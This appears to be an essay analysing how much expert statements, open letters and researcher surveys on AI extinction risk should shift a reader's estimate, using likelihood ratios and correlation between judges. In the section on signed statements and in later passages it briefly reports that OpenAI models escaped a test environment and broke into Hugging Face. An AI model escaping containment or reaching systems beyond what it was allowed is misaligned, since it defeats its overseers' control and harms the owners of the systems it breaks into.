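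For a judge who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, d is about 0.51 and the expected log likelihood ratio is about 0.13. The evidence from 350 independent judges of this kind would typically multiply the odds of a true claim by more than ten billion billion. With a correlation of 0.02 between judges, the typical factor falls to about 280, and it is 3.5 at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.3. A factor of 3.5 would raise a prior of 10% to about 28%.

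The answer depends heavily on how dependent the experts are, which nobody knows. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise finds, using a normal model, that the combined opinion is quite sensitive to this dependence. The normal model can also make strong agreement look too convincing, because it leaves out the limit of 1/b that a shared error sets on the likelihood ratio.

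### When experts report probabilities

Experts who report a probability have already combined their evidence with a starting probability. Averaging their reports ignores this. If two experts both say 10%, the average is 10%, but a reader's conclusion should depend on where the experts started and whether they learned the same things.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, describes the partial information framework, which is one way to think about this. In this framework, all forecasters share one probability model, and each makes the best use of the part of the available information they have. Their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The forecasts differ only because the forecasters use different information. This can happen even when they have the same facts, since one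 person may consider something that another leaves out.

Suppose two experts both start from a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Each then studies some evidence and reports 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so each expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 11. If both studied the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the reader should also say 10%. If their evidence was independent given the truth, the reader should multiply the starting odds by 11 twice, which gives odds of 121 to 99, or 55%.

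Suppose two experts both started from 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and came down to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each found evidence that divided the odds by three. If their evidence was independent, the reader should divide the starting odds by three twice. That gives odds of 1 to 27, or about 4%, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

In between, the effective number can replace the number of experts. If the signals are normal and equally correlated, as in the model above, the reader should raise the factor from one report to the power of the effective number, which is 1.33 for two experts with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what the reader should conclude when both experts report 10%.

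| Experts' shared prior | Same information | Correlation 0.5 | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives a related rule that pools opinions by weighting the logarithms of the experts' probabilities. The paper solves the case where the experts are independent and the case where the reader has no reason to treat them differently from one another.

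When forecasters hold different information, their combined estimate should often be further from the starting point than their average. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains this adjustment, called extremizing, using the partial information framework. If two forecasters start from 50% and each independently reaches 70%, their combined evidence supports 84%. According to the paper, the ideal estimate would use everything the forecasters know, but it generally can't be reconstructed from their probabilities alone.

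The shared prior is hard to specify for AI risk. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes it as representing the basic information that all forecasters have. AI researchers have never agreed on such a starting point, and few people who give a p(doom) say what they believed before they considered the evidence. A researcher who reports 10% might have started at 1% and been alarmed by the arguments, or started at 25% and been partly reassured. A reader who starts at 1% and assumes that the researchers did too will treat every report of 10% as evidence for the risk. But if the researchers started at 25%, their evidence counted against it, and two independent reports of 10% should lower the reader's estimate to about 0.1%, unless the reader has some reason to adopt their starting point.

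The framework also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated and share a common prior. Differences in the evidence they have seen seem unlikely to explain, on their own, why the published estimates of p(doom) are so far apart. Some forecasters must have started from different priors or misjudged the evidence, so the 55% and 4% in the example are best read as showing how much the assumptions matter.

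Asking experts an additional question can help separate what they share from what they know privately. Suppose two doctors each read the records of 20 patients, ten of whom are the same. Four of the ten shared patients recovered, and so did one of each doctor's ten other patients. Each doctor saw five recoveries in 20 and reports 25%. Averaging their reports also gives 25%, but this counts the shared records twice. Between them, the doctors read 30 records with six recoveries, which is 20%.

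*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, by Palley and Soll, proposes asking each judge for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. A doctor who knows which records they share would expect 25% of the other's ten private patients to have recovered, as in her own records. Adding the four shared recoveries, she would predict that the other doctor saw 6.5 recoveries in 20, or 32.5%. Someone who knows that half of the records were shared can work out from her two answers that the recovery rate was 40% in the shared records and 10% in her private ones, and then count each record once. Palley and Soll call this method pivoting. The best estimate here is below both doctors' reports, in the opposite direction from the average they predicted.

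### What the number leaves out

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If all judges share the same bias, the group's average has that bias too, and a larger effective number doesn't reduce it. Suppose judges overestimate a risk by 5 percentage points on average, and their individual errors around that figure are typically 10 points. The group's average then typically misses by about 6 points with an effective number of ten, and still misses by 5 with an unlimited effective number.

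Clemen and Winkler could test for such a lean because they had 45 or 46 outcomes for each type of forecast. The econometric models slightly overestimated output growth at longer horizons, but none of the 32 average errors Clemen and Winkler calculated differed significantly from zero. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll attributes the benefit of averaging to opinions falling on both sides of the truth, which he thinks requires people with different information and training. If researchers all overestimate the danger, or all underestimate it, averaging can't cancel their errors.

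The basic formula also treats all judges as equally good. Suppose two judges are independent, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. Their simple average has a variance of 2.5, so the better judge's estimate alone would be more accurate. The best weighting gives her 90% of the weight and lowers the variance to 0.9, only slightly better than her estimate alone. The pair is then equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges as good as she is, compared with 0.4 under a simple average.

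Weighting judges properly is difficult even with a record of their errors. In theory, the best weights depend on both accuracy and correlation, and Clemen and Winkler estimated them for the four econometric models from recent quarters. Because the models' errors were highly correlated, tiny changes in the estimated correlations produced very large changes in the weights. In one extreme case, based on only five quarters, the four growth forecasts lay between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. Over the whole study, a simple average had a mean squared error about 18% lower than a combination using the theoretically best weights, estimated from the previous 20 quarters.

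The effective number can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of majority votes, because it depends only on the average correlation. It works quite well for the urn model, where the limit of ten matches the crowd's actual performance. But when judges copy a leader one time in five, their correlation of 0.04 gives a limit of 25. A majority of 25 independent judges with competence 0.6 would be right about 85% of the time, while a very large crowd of these copiers is right only 60% of the time.

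### Why one question can't reveal the correlation

We cannot estimate ρ from how closely the experts agree on a single unresolved question, because their answers contain no information about the part of the error that everyone shares. Close agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of high correlation, nor is wide disagreement a reliable sign of independence.

Suppose 350 researchers estimate a probability, and their answers have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. That spread measures their private errors, which differ from person to person. A shared error would move all 350 answers by the same amount and leave the spread unchanged. The answers are therefore consistent with no shared error, in which case ρ is 0 and the mean is probably within about half a point of the truth. They are equally consistent with shared errors that are typically 5 points (ρ = 0.5) or 10 points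 (ρ = 0.8). If ρ is 0.8, the 350 researchers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Surveying more researchers would measure the mean and the spread more precisely but wouldn't help to distinguish these cases.

Disagreement doesn't reveal the size of the shared error either. If the answers ranged from 0% to almost 100%, the private errors would have to be large, which would mean a lower ρ for a shared error of a given size. But the average of a large crowd that disagrees widely can be just as wrong as that of a crowd whose members all give the same answer.

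Learning the answer to one question would help only a little in estimating the typical size of shared errors. An average 5 points too high would be unsurprising whether those errors were typically 3 points or 30. Extinction wouldn't provide even this much feedback, because it either happens or doesn't. If researchers say 10% and humanity survives, their estimate may have been right, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to use the outcome to correct the formula.

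Diebold and colleagues needed more than fifty years of quarterly forecasts to estimate the correlation for inflation, and their standard errors were still about 0.07. The same forecasters had a higher correlation on growth than on inflation, so ρ depends on both the group and the question. AI researchers have made predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as when a system will pass a particular test, and someone could measure the correlation between their errors. The result might not carry over to extinction, where researchers rely more on argument and less on experience. Pivoting wouldn't settle the matter either, because it shows how much of the experts' information is shared but not whether that information is misleading. Any estimate of ρ for AI risk therefore has to be based on how the researchers formed their opinions.

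## What signed statements on AI risk show

Most of the signatures cited since 2023 as evidence of expert concern about AI come from four public statements. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter appeared, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

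On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* was published (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas the pause letter, as Time observed, had not won over the most powerful people at AI companies. The Center sorts its signatories into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures". About three-fifths of the first fifty names are in the first group. The second includes a climate scientist, a Harvard law professor and Bill Gates.

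The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every cognitive task. They would lift the ban only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* describes the first signatories as public figures from across the political spectrum, including AI scientists, former military leaders and chief executives.

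The most recent list, "Pacing the Frontier", is open only to people who work at AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) showed 1,134 signatories on launch day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Within a week the total had passed 1,300, according to Josh Gottheimer's office (2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

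Adding up the four lists would count some people more than once. At least five of the first fifty people on the Center for AI Safety's list also signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later: Dario Amodei, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman. Hinton signed both the Center's statement and the one on superintelligence.

### What a signature commits its signer to

None of the four statements gives a probability, and only one mentions extinction in the text that people signed.

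| Statement | What signers ask for | Extinction in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No, but it warns of "loss of control of our civilization" |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Yes |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied | Only in the introduction |
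| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | No |

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for the least. It warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun our ability to understand or control the results, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. An employee who thinks this risk is about 1% could reasonably sign, because preparing for a slowdown requires little and might matter a great deal. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

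Organisers can usually get more signatures on a statement by softening its wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises "Pacing the Frontier" for getting this trade-off right. He thinks it deliberately leaves out the full scale of the danger so that people can sign without endorsing any particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, criticised this vagueness, complaining that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of their enclosures, while signatories might mean the end of humanity.

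The number of signatures on a statement doesn't show how much the signers' views differ. Two OpenAI employees signed the same statement, but Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan, while Leo Gao wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive.

Signatories also don't arrive at the wording independently. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. A thousand signatures therefore show only that each person found the wording acceptable, which is much weaker evidence than a thousand researchers writing the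 same sentence unprompted.

The wording of a statement also affects how strong a signature is as evidence of serious risk. If people would be half as likely to sign when the risk is negligible as when it is serious, the likelihood ratio is 2. If the wording is so mild that they would be 90% as likely to sign when the risk is negligible, the ratio is about 1.1.

### Why people signed the pause letter

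For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people who were among the first hundred signatories with public email addresses or had links to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the letter could have public impact.

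A large majority of the respondents did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others worried about misinformation, weapons, fraud, the power of a few companies, or people's emotional attachment to chatbots. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main concern was extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

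The study is a class paper without peer review, and its authors acknowledge the small sample and the selection bias. The bias could run either way, since signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves, or busy people with strong fears may have ignored the email. But the paper shows that a signature on this letter doesn't imply fear of extinction. Suppose four-fifths of the signatories would have signed out of concern about jobs or misinformation alone. If nobody had feared extinction, the letter would still have had about 900 names at launch instead of 1,100, and few readers would have noticed the difference.

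The Center for AI Safety's sentence is better evidence of concern about extinction, because extinction is the only danger from AI that it mentions. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both documents. In his interview with Struckman and Kupiec, he talked about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that pursue badly specified goals. Someone who read only that interview might not have guessed that he would also sign a statement on extinction.

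### How many people were asked

We can learn little from the length of a list of signatures unless we know how many people had the chance to sign. Suppose 20,000 people are eligible, and 2% of them would sign a warning even if the risk were negligible. An organiser who wrote to them all would collect about 400 names. A list of 350 could easily exist whether or not the risk is serious, so its existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

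How strongly a signed statement supports the view that AI risk is serious depends on how many people were asked to sign, and that number is missing. Suppose each person asked would sign with probability 0.3 if the risk were serious and 0.2 if it were negligible. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and a refusal has one of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, so about three refusals cancel one signature. If 350 people sign, their signatures outweigh the refusals only if the organisers asked fewer than about 1,400 people.

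Treating every person as independent would make the evidence overwhelming in one direction or the other. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, however, the people asked would be equivalent to ten independent judges. If the organisers asked 700 people, half signed, which is like five of the ten judges signing and five refusing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5⁵ × 0.875⁵, or about 3.9. If they asked 20,000, fewer than 2% signed, and the ratio is about 0.29.

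| | 350 signed out of 700 | 350 signed out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who signed | 50% | 1.75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.9 | 0.29 |
| A prior of 10% becomes | 30% | 3% |

The same 350 names can thus triple a reader's confidence or cut it by two-thirds.

The figures in the second column hold only if the people who didn't sign had considered the statement and rejected it, which is often not the case. Many probably never opened the email, or avoid public petitions on principle. In Struckman and Kupiec's study, 106 of the 143 people they wrote to did not contribute, although nearly all of them had cared enough about the subject to sign the letter. If people would sign 3% of the time when the risk is serious and 2% when it is negligible, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but silence has a ratio of about 0.99. Under those rates, 350 signatures out of 20,000 would leave the reader's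 odds almost unchanged.

"Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because someone has estimated what share of each company's staff signed it. thezvi reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of launch day, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% altogether. We can't tell from these figures how many employees had seen the statement before it was published. The headcounts also include people who know little about AI, as does the list of signatories, which includes a recruiter and an account executive. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. Anthropic's rate is about five times Google DeepMind's, but we can't tell how much of the gap is due to stronger beliefs,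 more active recruiting of signatories, or a chief executive who had signed.

Even the number of signatures can be uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 for the pause letter within two months, but the Future of Life Institute has since displayed 31,810. For the superintelligence statement, one of the institute's pages lists 71,390 signatures and another lists 134,015, perhaps because they were updated at different times. The institute also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names to the pause letter before publication. It says it has since improved its checks and that the signatures at the top of the list are genuine.

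### Opposing lists and named dissenters

Other experts have signed statements on the opposite side. In July 2023, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, organised an open letter that called AI a force for good, not an existential threat. More than 1,300 people signed it, over three times as many as had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement at launch. These counts can't show which view is more common among experts, because it isn't known how many people were asked to sign either one, and the two drew on different people. Readers who discount the length of the BCS list as evidence of safety should be just as cautious about the length of lists that warn of danger.

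A named expert known to have considered the question and disagreed is more informative than an anonymous person who may never have heard of the statement. Yann LeCun is the most prominent example. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and IT Brew (2023) noted that they signed the Center's statement while he, then head of AI research at Meta, did not. If all three are equally reliable, and as good at recognising a false alarm as a real risk, their two endorsements and one refusal are equivalent to a single endorsement. Citing Hinton and Bengio without LeCun leaves out the one refusal that we know to be deliberate.

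People who decline to sign may also think a statement is too weak or dislike its remedy, and a list of signatures doesn't show their reasons. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised the pause letter for dwelling on science-fiction dangers while neglecting real ones, a different objection from LeCun's.

### Four warnings in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed within minutes and put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. By 10 September, Chivers (2026) had reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic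 researcher's human extinction warning* that prominent figures in the field, including Hinton and the veteran safety researcher Paul Christiano, backed the warning.

The four warnings in three days contain less new evidence than they seem to, because much of Coxon's warning reported what other people thought. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity" and said that such phrases were "literal quotes from my colleagues at Anthropic". Hubinger is one of those colleagues, so his reply is strong evidence that Coxon described opinion inside Anthropic accurately. It's much weaker evidence that the opinion is right, since it comes from the group whose views Coxon had just reported.

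Hubinger's agreement was also easy to predict. His job is to look for ways safety methods might fail, and he and Coxon had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Christiano and Hinton had been giving high estimates for years. Suppose an observer would have expected each of these three to back such a warning with probability 0.95 if the risk were serious and 0.9 if it were not. Each endorsement multiplies the odds of serious risk by about 1.06, and all three together by about 1.18. If Coxon's warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would raise a prior of 10% to 14%, and the three endorsements that followed would raise it to 16%. Four independent warnings as strong as Coxon's would have raised it to 36%.

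Still, the later statements added some details. Hubinger gave a number and a time period. He also said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about future systems that improve themselves. Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If that was a change in his view, it is more informative than a restatement of an old one. The change may be largely due to incidents that every researcher had read about, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In that case, many people revising their estimates at once would be reacting to the same evidence.

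A statement that went against its author's known views would have been stronger evidence. If Yann LeCun had endorsed the warning, or Evan Hubinger had said his colleagues were exaggerating the risk, a reader would have had good reason to reconsider.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

People rarely say things that will cost them money unless they believe them, so a warning against one's own employer seems to deserve extra weight. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon, for example, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing to gain from boosting the company's valuation. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, which someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left out.

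The opposing argument is that AI companies profit from frightening people. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes two versions. Investors such as David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hamper smaller competitors. Others think the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, or distract regulators from issues such as data-centre construction. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their calls for regulation are sincere.

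This argument applies most to executives and least to people who have left the industry or never worked in it. It applies somewhat to "Pacing the Frontier", since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement and employees could sign it without opposing their employers. But companies can also lose a lot when governments take the dangers seriously. Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

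A warning can be weaker evidence of risk when the speaker has other motives for giving it. Suppose again that experts are worried with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not, so that an honest warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If half of the unworried experts would also issue a warning because it helps their company, the ratio falls to (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5)/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 1.14. If all of them would, the ratio falls to 1 and a warning provides no evidence about the risk.

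Personal sacrifice can restore the ratio to 1.5 by convincing us that the speaker is sincere. It can't raise the ratio further, because a sincere expert may still be wrong. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he is worried, but how strongly his worry suggests real danger depends on how well he and his colleagues can tell a dangerous technology from a safe one.

An expert's silence can be much weaker evidence of safety when speaking out could hurt their career. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press, and 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list of "Pacing the Frontier" signed anonymously. Suppose an expert who has considered the question has a 60% chance of being worried if the risk is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't. If worried experts always spoke up, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.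 If half of the worried ones keep quiet to protect their careers, the ratio is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Financial interests can also bias people who play down the risk. Investors in AI and employees who hold shares in AI companies lose money if governments slow AI down. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because regulation might help Anthropic should also discount Sacks's dismissal of them, since Sacks invests in AI.

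## What surveys of AI researchers show

Survey organisers know how many people they invited, how many answered and how much the answers differ, while a list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign. Katja Grace has led the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, the research project she runs, presents the fourth round.

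Researchers answered the fourth round of the survey in December 2024, but Grace's team published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The team received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

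The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered this question or either of two other versions of it, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

| Date of answers | Respondents | Median for an extinction-level outcome | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
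|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run effects such as human extinction. Later rounds included both that question and the newer one.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved less than that suggests. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% did so in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across all three wordings, just enough to move the median. The mean answer to the main question rose by about two points from its 2023 level, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial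 intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives as 16.2%, calculated from the 2023 data. If about half of the 2024 respondents saw this version, as in 2023, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two years by about one point, so the rise is probably real but small.

It's also odd that the median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while the expected arrival date of machines that outdo people at every task moved 14 years earlier. Researchers who think there is less time to make such machines safe would normally worry more. Perhaps good news about safety offset this, or perhaps many people say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

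### Who answered

Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published percentages are too high. Paul Christiano suggested a way to measure this in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 round. He calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the roughly 40% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more would represent only about 20% of the field.

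After the same correction, 26% of researchers in the 2024 round would still put the risk at 10% or more, down from 51%, and about 13% would put it at 25% or more, down from 26%. The true share who put the risk at 10% or more could be as low as 5% only if practically every worried researcher on the mailing list had replied.

A threefold difference is probably too large, for reasons Grace gives in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 round. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Her team wrote to every author it could find at the chosen venues, sent several reminders and paid respondents $50. People could look at the first three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering, and 95% of those who answered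 at least one reached the end. If everyone who left early or skipped the later extinction questions had been among the least worried, the median in 2023 would still have been 5%.

Some recipients might have recognised the organisers and guessed the survey's topic. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve answered, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones.

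Response rates also varied between groups. In 2023 women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so correcting for this would change little. People with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond and gave higher medians for an extinction-level outcome, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate. The median for that outcome was at least 5% among respondents from industry, among those from academia, and among those with first degrees from the United States, Europe and Asia.

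AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate of its 2023 survey by citing Hamilton (2003), an analysis of 199 surveys that predicts a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. So the rate was normal, but the sample could still be biased.

The 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, Grace's team attributes this to the companies publishing less and less at the venues where it looked for names. These researchers work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, so they are more likely to have information that other respondents lack. They also have a financial interest in the answer. Everyone answered long before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the results can't show how that changed opinion.

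### How the wording changes the answer

To check whether the wording mattered, Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances. The second asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third asked only about the next 100 years. In 2023 the median estimates were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

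Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome the survey asked about, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet the median estimate was higher when the question specified loss of control. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any individual's. The more specific story seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. AI Impacts regards the results as robust because every version produced a median of at least 5%. That is reasonable for judging whether researchers consider the risk negligible, but less reassuring for judging how large they think it is, since changing a few words doubled the answer.

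The question about "extremely bad" outcomes has a different weakness. It asks respondents to divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and they may put a little on each, even if they would never have thought of the extremely bad one unprompted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians from 2016 of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues (2022) found 2% for "extremely bad" with a similar but not identical question.

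Researchers are also inconsistent about when AI will arrive. In the 2024 round, they expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Other respondents were asked when every occupation could be automated, and their answers implied 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If wording can shift researchers' forecasts about their own field by half a century, their estimates of extinction are probably no steadier.

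The largest framing effect on record comes from Karger and colleagues (2023), whose study AI Impacts discusses in its *FAQ*. They showed a group of people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Perhaps people who say 5% really mean something tiny. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that many respondents gave figures well above 10%, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing tiny ones, and that, as far as Grace knows, nobody else has found an effect like this. These are good reasons to think most respondents didn't mean one in a million, but it's harder to say whether someone who wrote 5% would defend it against 1%.

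Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. It also says that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has increasingly focused on AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement say this distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

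AI Impacts answers this kind of criticism in two ways. First, half of the respondents in 2023 read about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Second, Grace doesn't claim that researchers' guesses are reliable forecasts. She says they are worth hearing because they disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Her second reply is convincing for that limited point, but people who quote the median as the size of the risk usually infer much more.

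### Respondents who had barely thought about it

Grace's best argument against activist selection comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". In 2023 her team looked separately at people who answered "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). These people were unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, yet their median matched the headline figure of 5%, so activists can't have produced that figure.

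But if people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as everyone else, their answers probably contain little information. A respondent who hasn't examined the question would probably say 5% whether or not the evidence pointed to real danger, so the answer's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Researchers who have never thought about extinction may still know something useful, because training neural networks every day gives them some sense of how predictable the networks are. But nearly everyone in the field has this knowledge, so hearing it from many researchers should raise confidence roughly as much as hearing it from one. The 5% estimate might also reflect reasonable doubt about the arguments for risk. In 2016, half of the respondents thought there was at most a 40% chance that the intelligence-explosion argument, which says that AI could rapidly improve itself,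 was broadly correct. A researcher who gives an argument like this a one-in-five chance of being correct, and thinks disaster would follow in a quarter of those cases, would estimate a 5% chance of disaster.

In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which is fewer than 300 people if all 2,778 respondents answered the question. Those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought reported similar, though somewhat higher, probabilities than the rest. This is mild evidence for the risk, because if the arguments were obviously bad, people who spent time on them should have ended up less worried. However, people who are already worried are more likely to spend time on the subject, and that alone could explain the difference.

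Grace's result therefore makes the sample look more representative but each answer less informative. It is a reason to trust the survey more as a measure of what the field believes, but to give less weight to the number of respondents when judging whether AI is dangerous.

### Other questions to other experts

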